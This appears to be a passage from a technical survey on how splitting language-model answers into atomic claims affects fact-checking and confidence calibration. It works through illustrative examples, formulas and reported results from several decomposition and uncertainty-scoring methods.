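Suppose a model writes that Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998, and a researcher samples ten more answers. The win appears in eight of them, five of which give the year as 1998. The sampling consistency of the full claim is 0.5. If the decomposer drops the year, the consistency rises to 0.8, although the model and its answers are the same.

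This follows from a general rule. Let claim $A$ entail claim $B$, as "won the medal in 1998" entails "won the medal". Any sampled answer that entails $A$ also entails $B$, because entailment carries over from one step to the next. The answers that support $A$ are therefore a subset of those that support $B$. Writing $K_A$ and $K_B$ for these two sets and $K$ for all the samples, a perfect entailment check gives

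$$\text{Conf}(A) = \frac{|K_A|}{|K|} \ \le\ \frac{|K_B|}{|K|} = \text{Conf}(B)$$

The rule also holds for the variant that ignores silent answers. Any answer that contradicts "won the medal" also contradicts "won the medal in 1998", so no more answers contradict the shorter claim than the full one, and at least as many support it. If two of the eight answers give a different year and one gives no year, the full claim scores 5 out of 7, or 0.71, and the shorter claim scores 8 out of 8.

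The chance of being true obeys the same inequality, since $B$ is true whenever $A$ is:

$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

Neither inequality limits how much confidence or accuracy rises, and calibration depends on the difference between the two. Suppose 100 statements like the one about the medal each have a confidence of 0.5, and 50 are true. Removing the years raises the confidence of each to 0.8. If 80 are now true, the scores are still calibrated. If only 60 are true, the model looks overconfident by 20 points, which could happen if its sampled answers repeatedly name prizes people never won and differ only in the year. If 95 are true, it looks underconfident by 15 points, perhaps because some of the sampled answers are too short to mention the prize.

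Real entailment models evaluate each pair of texts separately, so they can break the rule by scoring a claim higher than a weaker claim that it entails. When this happens on the same samples, the model has made at least one mistake. Researchers can therefore find such mistakes without a reference source.

Decomposers lose details like the year more often in some texts than in others. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) measured the share of a sentence's dates, numbers, amounts and names that appear in at least one extracted claim. Across four language models used as decomposers, the share was at least 99% for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences but 82% to 95% for 1,000 news items. The researchers suggest this is because news sentences contain more names and figures. The measure matches strings, so it can count a rephrased detail as lost.

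The measure can also miss a real loss. One of their examples, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline," is split into the claims that the database crashed at 09:18 and that the website went offline. The score is perfect because the time appears in the first claim, but the second claim has lost both its time and its cause.

When Tran and colleagues gave the decomposer a list of the missing details and asked for a repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 84% to nearly 100% on the news items. However, about 4% of the repairs on a set of social-media-style sentences introduced new merged claims. In one case, the model merged "the vaccine was tested on 3,200 volunteers" back into the claim that the vaccine reduced symptoms by 35%.

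### When the model's own doubt disappears

As described earlier, removing "probably" from "probably born in Uppsala" can turn a justified warning into an error. It also distorts confidence estimates based on sampling consistency. Suppose all ten sampled answers say that Lindqvist was probably born in Uppsala. A strict entailment judge will find that none of them entails the unhedged claim and give it a confidence of 0. A lenient judge will treat "probably born" as support and give it a confidence of 1. Neither score reflects the moderate doubt in all ten answers. If the decomposer keeps the hedge, all ten answers support the hedged claim and its confidence is 1, but it is unclear what would make that claim false.

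Dropping an attribution causes a different problem, because the attributed statement and the bare claim don't entail each other. If Lindqvist's rivals said that she stole the idea but she didn't, dropping "her rivals said" turns a true statement into a false claim. Dropping the attribution can also hide a model's error. If the answer cites a nonexistent obituary for the fact that she was Swedish, the claim "Lindqvist was Swedish" is true and the invented source goes unchecked.

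Some prompts are designed to prevent these losses. Magomere and colleagues use one that tells the decomposer to list the relations in a sentence before splitting it, including attribution, cause, condition, time, comparison and negation. The decomposer may extract a quotation word for word only if the claim also names who said it.

### How to label a hedged claim

As *UNCLE* (2025) points out, most studies of long-form factuality split texts into claims and check them without examining whether the texts express uncertainty or whether those expressions are accurate. A researcher who wants to keep the hedges has to decide what makes a hedged claim true.

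Labeling the sentence true or false with its hedge intact works badly. Hardly any evidence could refute "Lindqvist might have been born in Uppsala", so a model could raise its accuracy by adding "might" to everything. A claim with "probably" is slightly easier to refute, but whether something was probable depends on what the speaker knew, which a reference source doesn't record.

*LoGU* (2024) sorts claims into supported, refuted and hedged. It judges unhedged claims by whether they are correct and hedged claims by whether the model was actually uncertain, which rewards a model for hedging when it is uncertain. But an ordinary calibration test needs a true-or-false label for each claim, so it leaves out the hedged claims, where the model expressed the most doubt.

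A third approach splits the sentence into a bare claim and a phrase expressing confidence. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses a prompt to do this for 16 expressions, from "certain" to "impossible". For example, "X was certainly not born in 1985" becomes the claim "X was not born in 1985" and the phrase "certainly". The verifier labels the bare claim, and the phrase serves as the model's stated confidence.

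That requires turning phrases into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), people rated how confident a sentence sounds on a scale from 0 to 100. The examples below each have five ratings:

| Wording | Range of ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that ..." | 85–95 | 90 |
| No hedge | 70–85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that ..." | 60–80 | 70 |
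| "I would say ..." | 55–70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been ..." | 45–65 | 55 |

These are single sentences about different subjects, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the raters did not read the sentence with no confidence marker as a claim of certainty. By these averages, a decomposer raises the confidence a reader perceives by about 23 points when it drops "if I recall correctly, it might have been", and lowers it by about 12 when it drops "I'm positive".

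Raters also disagree by 10 to 20 points on each sentence, so it is better to map a phrase to a range than to a single value. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore fits a distribution to the ratings for each phrase, using three small language models instead of human raters.

Negative hedges need extra care. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama 4 model that judged hedged sentences gave low confidence to "probably not" and "highly unlikely", which makes sense if the scores are probabilities of the positive statement. If the bare claim keeps the "not", as in the example about 1985, giving it the same score would count the negation twice. A score of 0.2 for "probably not born in Uppsala" is the probability that she was born there, so the claim that she wasn't should get 0.8.

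If the decomposer stores each hedge separately from its claim, a calibration test can use the hedge as a measure of the model's confidence. Suppose a model introduces 100 claims with "probably", and 70 of the claims themselves are true. If "probably" stands for 0.7, the model is perfectly calibrated on those claims. But if the decomposer discards the word and the researcher treats each claim as stated with certainty, the model looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

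### Four kinds of error and their effect on verdicts

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) studied why splitting a text sometimes makes fact-checking worse. They examined cases in which a verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after it was split, and sorted the errors into four types.

Omission covers missing facts and missing relations. One input is the claim that other countries have proved the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug. The decomposer split this into the claims that the FDA withdrew approval, that hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID drug, and that "other countries have proved something." The last claim is an extreme case of the entailment rule, because it omits so much that it can hardly be false.

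Ambiguity covers claims that don't identify their subject, such as "The bacterium causes tuberculosis." Over-decomposition covers needless or repeated claims, and it can also change the meaning. For example, the Arctic Ocean lies between North America, Europe and Asia, but one decomposition states separately that it "is surrounded by the land masses of Europe", as if Europe alone enclosed it.

The fourth type is alteration. Given the false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, a decomposer wrote four claims denying it, one for each pairing of man and institution. A verifier would correctly label all four true, so an entirely false text would score 100%.

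Different prompts lead to different errors. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors and found that FActScore's prompt produced far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. GPT-4o agreed with human judgments on 83% of a sample of 100 decompositions.

They then measured how splitting affected the verdict on a whole text. Each verifier scored the claims separately, and a harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply, combined the scores. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing earns 50%:

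| Verifier and texts | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the short Wikipedia claims, splitting slightly helped the weak verifier, AlignScore, with two of the three prompts. It hurt the much stronger MiniCheck with all three. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each split and each search for evidence can go wrong. If $A(k)$ is a verifier's accuracy on inputs of complexity $k$, the change in performance is

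$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original text, $k_d$ the lower complexity of its claims, $e_r$ the chance that a single search misleads the verifier, and $E$ the combined chance of error from the splitting and all the searches. Let $e_r$ be 0.05 and $E$ be 0.15. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on simpler claims improves from 0.57 to 0.68 overall. A strong one that rises only from 0.90 to 0.95 falls from about 0.86 to 0.81.

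Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error rates, so the formula is an explanation and not a fitted model, but a further experiment supports it. They built texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of claims. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often "supported" verdicts are right with the share of supported texts the verifier finds. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no larger than the number of sentences, which is much coarser than one fact per claim.

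Correcting the errors can improve accuracy considerably. When a model reviewed FActScore-style claims for the four types of error and rewrote the list, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. The gain for VeriScore's claims was only one point. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking method for veterinary answers, found that the errors mattered less. A manual check of 120 passages found five slight changes of meaning and six other problems, and correcting the faulty lists changed the combined scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average.

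All these results concern verdicts on whole texts. No one has measured how the same errors affect the calibration of single claims.

### Attaching the qualifier to the fact

Keeping every qualifier inside the claim brings back the merged-claim problem, because one wrong year makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* keeps a fact and its qualifiers together but judges them separately. It stores the simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches any qualifiers with labels. For the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments, the triple holds the country and its population, and the date and the exclusion are separate qualifiers. Causes and sources can also be qualifiers.

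The search for evidence and the verifier both use the full set, so the verifier knows which population figure it is checking. If the evidence doesn't support the fact, the verifier marks the part that is wrong. The score counts the triple and each qualifier as one unit:

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

If Lindqvist won the Berg Medal but not in 1998, the statement gets one unit out of two. Labeling the whole claim as one unit would give it zero, and a decomposer that dropped the year would give it a full score.

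The researchers compared the resulting scores with human annotations of 157 ChatGPT biographies. TriQua's average error ranged from 0.079 to 0.085, depending on which of five language models was used. When they scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, the error rose to between 0.092 and 0.101. VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside its sentences, had errors of 0.087 to 0.090. The improvement is consistent but small, and it partly reflects how the annotations were made. The human annotators worked from finely split facts, so a score that counts qualifiers separately resembles theirs more closely.

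Qualifiers also seem to preserve the meaning of complicated sentences. For GPT-4 answers on a range of topics, one judge model rated 98.5% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the source text, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of those from RefChecker, which uses plain triples. Judge models flagged a misused qualifier in only 1% to 2% of cases, though they agreed only moderately on which ones.

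For short claims that came with their evidence, not splitting was still best. The largest model tested reached an F1 of 86.2% on the original claims and 85.9% with TriQua, and a smaller one reached 87.6% and 83.5%. TriQua rejected more supported claims because a whole claim is rejected if any one part is judged refuted.

TriQua produces no confidence scores, but its structure suggests a way to assign them. In the medal example, the triple would have a confidence of 0.8. The year's confidence would be the probability that it is right given that she won, which is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the two gives back 0.5 for the full statement. A reader could then see that the model is more sure of the medal than of the date. A researcher testing the second number would have to use only the statements whose triple is true.

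### Decomposers that correct the text

In the four denials about the World Bank, the decomposer replaced what the text said with what is true. When a text conflicts with what a language model remembers, the model sometimes writes what it remembers instead. *DecMetrics* warns that this can inflate a factuality score. If a text gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the decomposer writes December 18, 1949, the fact-checker credits the text with a date it never stated.

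Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured how often this happens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote biographies of well-known people, and Yen changed a year in 176 of them. The same model then split the altered biographies into claims under different instructions. An entailment model counted the claims that contradicted the biography and matched what the decomposer remembered:

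| Instruction to the decomposer | Claims | Contradicting the text |
|---|---|---|
| Check facts from memory and correct errors | 1,449 | 4.3% |
| Replace vague phrases with known details | 1,744 | 0.5% |
| FActScore-style examples | 3,082 | 0.3% |
| Follow formatting rules | 1,730 | 0.3% |
| List atomic claims and resolve pronouns | 1,748 | 0.2% |
| Use only the passage | 1,799 | 0.2% |

The 4.3% figure looks low because most claims contain no year. Of the 170 claims that contained the original or the altered year, 108 restored the original. The entailment model missed about half of these, so 4.3% is an underestimate. The figures for the plainer instructions are overestimates. Yen read the 13 claims flagged under the FActScore-style and pronoun instructions and found only two real corrections. Most of the others were broken sentences, such as one that dropped the start of "St. Louis, Missouri"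 and so described a poet named Louis.

On this evidence, decomposers silently correct errors mainly when asked to correct them. The experiment covers only one small model, one kind of change and famous people, whose dates the model has learned well, so it doesn't show how often decomposers correct errors in ordinary use.

Yen also did not measure what such a correction does to later scores, but the steps are easy to follow. Suppose an answer states that Lindqvist won the medal in 1988, the true year is 1998, and the decomposer writes 1998. The verifier labels the claim true. Its sampling consistency depends on what the model usually says, as in this example with ten samples, one of which gives no year:

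| | Most samples say 1998 | Most samples say 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim as written (1988, false) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Corrected claim (1998, true) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the first case, the answer contained an error that the model seldom makes. One version is a false claim with low confidence, and the other is a true claim with high confidence. Both look well calibrated, so the change barely affects the test result. But a tool that shows confidence beside each statement would put 0.8 next to the wrong year.

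In the second case, the model has high confidence in the wrong year. A calibration test should find this error, but the correction replaces it with a true claim at low confidence, which makes an overconfident model look underconfident. Asking the model directly could hide the error altogether, because the model might give the corrected claim a high rating when shown the right year.

Running the decomposer again doesn't reveal its corrections, because it tends to make the same ones each time. In an earlier run of the experiment, SelfCheckGPT, which checks for disagreement between samples, detected corrections no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Comparing each claim with the original text works much better. An entailment model separated restored years from copied ones almost perfectly, though Yen notes that a changed year is an easy case.

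### Copying claims word for word

The most direct remedy is to forbid rewriting. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) does this in HallDetect, a system that checks whether a text is faithful to its source document. Its prompt, which the paper calls copy-faithful, tells the extractor to take each claim exactly as the answer states it, even if it looks wrong or contradictory, and not to use outside knowledge or fix anything. Copying "probably born in Uppsala" and "won the Berg Medal in 1988" this way keeps the hedge in the first and the error in the second.

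Splitting the text removes context. The prompt also asks for standalone sentences, and the two demands conflict whenever a sentence begins with a pronoun such as "she". Oukelmoun and colleagues say the main weakness of their pipeline is that pronouns get separated from their antecedents, which causes the entailment model to flag contradictions that aren't there.

Copying claims verbatim also limits how finely a decomposer can split a sentence. In "Mara Lindqvist, a Swedish chemist, was probably born in Uppsala and won the Berg Medal in 1998", no continuous span states only who won the medal, so the extractor has to reword slightly or keep the sentence whole. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims per answer, which suits the short summaries in its tests better than long answers.

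Nobody has shown that the strict wording is necessary. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test their system without it, and in Yen's experiment an instruction to use only the passage did no better than a neutral request for atomic claims. A decomposer that is allowed to resolve pronouns but not to correct facts probably loses less than one given the strict wording.

Checking entailment in both directions after the split can catch errors that the instruction doesn't prevent. Testing whether the answer entails each claim catches a corrected year and, with a strict judge, a missing "probably". It can't catch a missing restriction, because "Lindqvist won the Berg Medal" does follow from the longer sentence. DecMetrics therefore adds a completeness score, the probability that all the claims together entail the original text. That score should drop if no claim mentions 1998.

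## How each scoring method reacts to the form of a claim

After the decomposer rewrites an answer as a list of claims, each scoring method assigns every claim a number. Token-based methods use the words of the original answer, sampling methods look for the claim in other answers, and question-based methods turn the claim into a question. The same change in wording can therefore raise one method's score, lower another's and leave a third's unchanged.

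### Tracing a claim back to the answer

A token-based score has to trace each claim back to words in the answer. LitCab, the calibration method of Liu and colleagues, uses GPT-3.5-turbo to identify a passage for each claim, then traces the claim to the whole sentence that shares the longest string with that passage.

All claims from one sentence then have the same score, however many there are. Suppose the sentence about Mara Lindqvist, the Swedish chemist who was probably born in Uppsala and won the Berg Medal in 1998, scores 0.75, and only the birthplace is wrong. In the three-claim list from the first example, two of three claims are true, so the score is 8 points too high. In the five-claim list, four of five are true, so it is 5 points too low. The score can't show that the birthplace is the doubtful part in either case.

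In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) match single words instead. They give ChatGPT a claim and its original sentence and ask which words in the sentence help derive the claim. For the birthplace claim, a good match would be "Mara Lindqvist", "born" and "Uppsala". With this method, two claims from the same sentence can have different scores.

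In biographies by Vicuna 13B, a small open model, about 5% of claims could not be matched to words in the original sentence, because ChatGPT either gave no answer or listed words that weren't there. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out. An automatic fact-checker marked 78.2% of the remaining 3,617 as supported. For the full list, the share would be between about 74%, if all the excluded claims were false, and about 79%, if all were true. The excluded claims are probably not a random sample, since claims worded differently from the answer are harder to match.

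### Claim-conditioned probability

A token can have a low probability even when the model is not uncertain about a fact. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what sort of information to give next, which synonym to use, and which specific value is right. Only the last bears on whether the claim is true, and their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) score is meant to isolate it.

For each word, the method takes the ten most likely candidates and puts each in the word's place. An entailment model compares every new version with the original. A candidate that entails the original counts as the same meaning, and one that contradicts it counts as a different value for the same sort of fact. The method ignores neutral candidates, because they would have begun a different claim. The score of the word $x_j$ is

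$$CCP(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in E \cup D} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $E$ is the set of candidates that entail the original, including the word itself, and $D$ the set that contradict it. Suppose that after "won the Berg Medal in" the model gives 0.40 to "1998", 0.10 to "1988", 0.30 to "Stockholm" and 0.20 to "recognition". The last two are neutral, so the score for "1998" is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, twice its token probability. Function words such as "in" always score 1, and the claim's confidence is the product over its matched words.

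When both methods used the same matched words, CCP ranked claims better than the plain product of token probabilities for all four models tested in English. For Vicuna, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Fadeeva and colleagues measured only ranking, not calibration.

The claim also determines the context for the entailment check, which consists only of the matched words before the word being scored. The same word in the same answer can therefore score differently in two claims if the matching step puts different words before it. In a test on Vicuna's biographies, using the matched words as context gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the word alone and 0.59 for the whole sentence up to that word. The whole sentence did worse because the entailment model focused on the shared text and labeled too many candidates as entailed.

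*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence on the claim. Its score is high when the likely tokens at one position contradict each other, as when a model splits its probability between prices of 1,699 and 1,499 dollars. The test for contradiction is whether two tokens tend to have the same neighbors in Wikipedia, which doesn't involve the claim. Each token therefore has one score, and the claim only determines which scores to combine.

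Dentan and colleagues also cut each answer into segments instead of rewriting it, which gave 9,359 claims from 698 answers. The segments don't need to be matched back to the answer's text, and they don't overlap. But a segment like "and won the Berg Medal in 1998" has no subject, so a verifier cannot check it without the rest of the answer.

### Shared words, added words and new wording

Rewritten claims often share words. The five-claim list contains both "won the Berg Medal" and "won the Berg Medal in 1998". Leaving out the name, suppose the word scores are 0.9 for "won", 0.5 for "Berg", 0.95 for "Medal" and 0.95 for "1998":

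| Claim | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist won the Berg Medal. | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998. | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The longer claim entails the shorter one, so it can't be more probable. The product of the word probabilities never scores it higher, because each extra word multiplies the product by at most 1, but the geometric mean can, because adding a word with a probability above the current mean raises it. The drawback of the product is that it penalizes claims for being long.

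Choosing between the product and the geometric mean hardly affects ranking. Fadeeva and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.66 with the product and 0.65 with the geometric mean. Dentan and colleagues compared several ways to combine tokens and found the product best for every method they tested. Neither team compared the options on calibration, where a difference as large as that between 0.41 and 0.80 would matter a great deal.

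Words shared between claims also affect the highlighting a reader sees. Fadeeva and colleagues highlight the words of unreliable claims, except for words that also belong to a reliable one. If "won the Berg Medal" passes the threshold and "won the Berg Medal in 1998" does not, this method highlights only the year, as a reader would want. But if "won the Berg Medal" is doubtful and the decomposer adds the safe claim that Lindqvist won a medal, the method no longer highlights "won" and "Medal".

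Words that the decomposer adds have no score, because the matching step searches only the original sentence. Suppose the decomposer takes a description from elsewhere in the answer and writes "Mara Lindqvist, the Norwegian chemist, won the Berg Medal." The confidence comes from the words about the medal, but a strict verifier rejects the claim if the nationality is wrong. A similar mismatch occurs when the decomposer silently corrects an error. If the answer gives the wrong year, 1988, and the decomposer writes the correct one, 1998, ChatGPT may match the claim to "1988", so the correct year gets the confidence of the wrong one.

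Even when a claim is matched perfectly to the original text, its score depends on which mention the matching step finds, because a token's probability depends on everything the model has already written. The first mention of the Berg Medal might have a probability of 0.5 and a second mention, three paragraphs later, 0.99, since by then the model is repeating itself. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), a classification of model errors by the kinds of score that can detect them, lists this as an open problem for long answers.

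A researcher could avoid matching by giving the claim to the model as new text and computing the probability of its words, but the result would depend on the decomposer's phrasing. The model has to predict the prize from the person in "Mara Lindqvist won the Berg Medal", but the person from the prize in "The Berg Medal went to Mara Lindqvist". If the medal has had fifty winners, a model that can name them all might still give her name a probability of only 0.02 in the second sentence. Both sentences state the same fact, but their scores would still differ after adjusting for length.

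Fadeeva and colleagues object on similar grounds to earlier work that scored one model's text with another model's probabilities, because the scoring model might have written something else. The objection also applies to claims scored as new text, since the answering model didn't choose their words.

### Answers that don't mention the claim

Sampling consistency needs no matching, because a judge compares the meaning of the claim with whole answers. Here the form of the claim matters because it determines how many of the new answers mention the subject at all. Suppose that of 20 new answers, 8 support a claim, 2 contradict it and 10 don't mention it:

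| Answers that don't mention the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count against it | 8 / 20 | 0.40 |
| Left out | 8 / (8 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Count in its favor | (8 + 10) / 20 | 0.90 |

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the first two options. For biographies by Llama3-8B, counting unmentioned claims as unsupported gave an ECE of 10.0 percentage points and an AUROC of 83.1%. Ignoring the answers that didn't mention a claim gave an ECE of 37.4 points and an AUROC of 64.2%. The difference in ECE was smaller on the other two sets of prompts, at 8.5 against 12.6 for LongFact and 11.1 against 21.9 for WildHallu. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern.

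If every claim had a confidence of 1, the ECE and the Brier score would both equal the share of false claims. For the Llama3-8B biographies scored with the second option, they were 37.4 and 37.3, so nearly all claims probably had a confidence close to 1, and about 37% of them were false. False claims can score this high because different samples seldom contradict one another's invented details. If one biography claims that Lindqvist climbed a certain mountain in 1972, the others invent different details without denying the climb. A single answer that repeats the claim then gives it a confidence of 1 / 1. If no answer mentions it, the formula becomes 0 / 0 and the researcher has to choose a value.

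Still, an answer can leave out a claim for reasons other than uncertainty. Let $m$ be the chance that a new answer addresses the claim's subject, and $s$ the chance that it agrees with the claim when it does. The first option estimates $m \times s$ and the second estimates $s$. If the model knows the topic of Lindqvist's thesis perfectly but mentions it in only one biography out of ten, the first option gives that claim a confidence of 0.1. A biography has limited space, so the first option gives narrow facts low scores even when the model knows them.

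Splitting or merging claims changes where this effect appears. Suppose all 20 answers call Lindqvist a Swedish chemist and one adds that she kept bees. Under the first option, her nationality and profession each score 1 as separate claims and her beekeeping scores 0.05, but a merged claim with all three facts scores 0.05. Under the second option, the merged claim scores 1, because the nineteen answers that don't mention bees are excluded.

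In biographies, ignoring whether a detail recurs lowered AUROC by 19 points, so recurrence appears to be useful evidence there. A model tends to repeat details it has learned, while those it invents tend to vary between responses. This pattern may be weaker when the prompt leaves the choice of facts open. Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment, which counts unmentioned claims as unsupported, ranked single claims better than the other two options in all ten of their settings. But they also averaged the scores over whole answers to science and geography prompts, which ask only for some facts about a topic. There, non-contradiction, which counts omission in a claim's favor, was among the scores that best tracked accuracy. They suggest that averaging noisy scores partly explains the shift in rankings. The freer choice of facts may also contribute.

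### Merging claims across samples

A graph-based method splits all the sampled answers into claims, not just the one under test. Mingjian Jiang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Core, proposed it in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024). As Bouchard and colleagues describe it, a language model merges the lists one after another into a single list of unique claims. Each claim and each answer becomes a point in a graph, and a line joins a claim to every answer that entails it. A claim's confidence is a measure of how central it is. One such measure is closeness centrality:

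$$C(s) = \frac{m + 2(|S| - 1)}{\sum_{v \ne s} d(s, v)}$$

Here $m$ is now the number of answers, $|S|$ is the number of merged claims, and $d(s,v)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path from claim $s$ to another point $v$.

The merging model must determine whether two claims are the same. One answer may state that Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998, another that she won it in the late 1990s, and a third only that she won it. Fewer answers entail the merged claim if it keeps the exact year than if it states only that she won. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, the merged list from ten samples was about three times as long as the list from one answer, so each merged claim replaced three or four original claims on average. Chauhan names aligning paraphrased and reordered claims as another open problem.

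A merging mistake can change the score of a claim it doesn't involve. Suppose claim A appears in two of four answers and claim B appears in all four. Claim A is one step from each of the two answers that contain it, three steps from each of the other two, and two steps from claim B, for a total of 10. Its closeness is 6 / 10 = 0.60. If the merging model lists two equivalent wordings of claim B as separate claims, the closeness of claim A rises to 8 / 12 = 0.67, though the answers haven't changed. The share of answers that support claim A stays at 0.50.

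PageRank, another centrality measure, depends directly on the number of claims because its values across the whole graph add up to 1. Answers in these experiments had about 25 claims, so a graph would contain roughly 75 merged claims and 10 answers, and the average value would be about 0.012. Around 70% of the claims were true, and the gap between that share and the average value probably explains why the ECE for PageRank was above 0.6 in every setting. A finer split would lower the values further. The ranking of claims did not suffer, since in all ten settings the best graph-based score had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best score from direct comparison with the samples.

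A simpler alternative pairs each unit with the most similar unit in every sample. Bouchard and colleagues used it only for sentences, because comparing 25 claims with those in ten samples would take about 6,250 comparisons per prompt. A sample that doesn't mention the subject can still add to the score. One version rescales a similarity measure so that even unrelated texts usually receive about 0.5, which means the closest sentence counts as about half a vote of support even if it is unrelated.

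### Claims that make bad questions

For their question-based scores, Bouchard and colleagues had a language model turn each claim into a question, which the original model then answered six times. The score is the average agreement between the first answer and each of the other five. The method never compares the answers with the claim itself, so the claim affects the score only through the question. If a biography gives Lindqvist's birthplace as Gothenburg and the model answers "Uppsala" all six times, the false claim gets a confidence of 1.

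The method also needs a question with one right answer, and some atomic claims don't allow one. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could name a different correct profession each time and receive a low score. Other wordings also fail, because "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer being tested.

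The original sentence, which lists all five professions, leads to a better question: "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" The full list is then the only correct answer, provided the sentence includes every profession she held. A model that omits one profession in some of its answers will still look inconsistent.

Many small claims lead to questions with one correct answer, such as a person's birthplace or date of birth, but questions about professions, awards or children may have several. Making a claim more specific can narrow its question to one answer, but that question may test only part of the claim. For example, "Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998" becomes "When did Lindqvist win the Berg Medal?", which assumes she won it. The model may answer "1998" every time even if she never did. The score then reflects confidence in the year, while the label covers the whole claim.

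This table gives the AUROC of the best question-based score for claims and for sentences:

| Model | Biographies, claims | Biographies, sentences | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
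| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With question-based scoring, sentences did better than claims in seven of the ten settings. With direct comparison against samples, claims did better in all ten, so the bad questions seem to cancel an advantage that small units otherwise have. The test was slightly uneven, however, because each sentence had two questions and each claim only one.

### Larger units or more questions

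Farquhar and colleagues' work on semantic entropy uses larger units, called factoids, which avoid some of these bad questions because they give the question writer more information. But each factoid is also a merged claim.

Semantic entropy includes the original claim when grouping the new answers, but it doesn't record which group the claim is in. Suppose the claim is that Lindqvist was born in Gothenburg. If two of three new answers agree and one says Uppsala, the groups have three members and one. If all three say Uppsala, the group sizes are the same. The entropy is 0.56 both times, although the answers mostly support the claim in the first case and all contradict it in the second.

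Fan and colleagues keep the claims small in IUQ but allow up to three questions for each. Their reason is that decomposers don't always finish the job. "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan" still contains a year and a place. For GPT-4o, 4,759 claims from biographies led to 10,433 questions, or 2.2 per claim. The model answers each question three times and then estimates what percentage of the answers contradict the claim or any earlier claim in the same text. The faithfulness of claim $c$ is

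$$F(c) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_c|} \sum_{q \in Q_c} X_q$$

where $Q_c$ is the set of questions and $X_q$ the share of contradicting answers to question $q$. If every answer confirms Osaka and every answer contradicts 1976, the claim about Nobuhiro has a faithfulness of 0.5. Had the decomposer split it, the place would have 1 and the year 0. Averaging over questions therefore detects the error but understates it for the merged claim, which is false if either part is wrong.

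The order and number of the claims matter too. Because an early mistake can lead a model to invent details that fit it, IUQ passes doubt on from each claim to the later ones:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

The method then combines the weight $W$ with sampling consistency. The formula measures distance in claims, not words, so doubt fades sooner if the decomposer splits the intervening text more finely. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for illustration, doubt shrinks to 37% of its original size after two claims and to 8% after five. If the decomposer states the doubtful fact three times, the formula adds its doubt three times.

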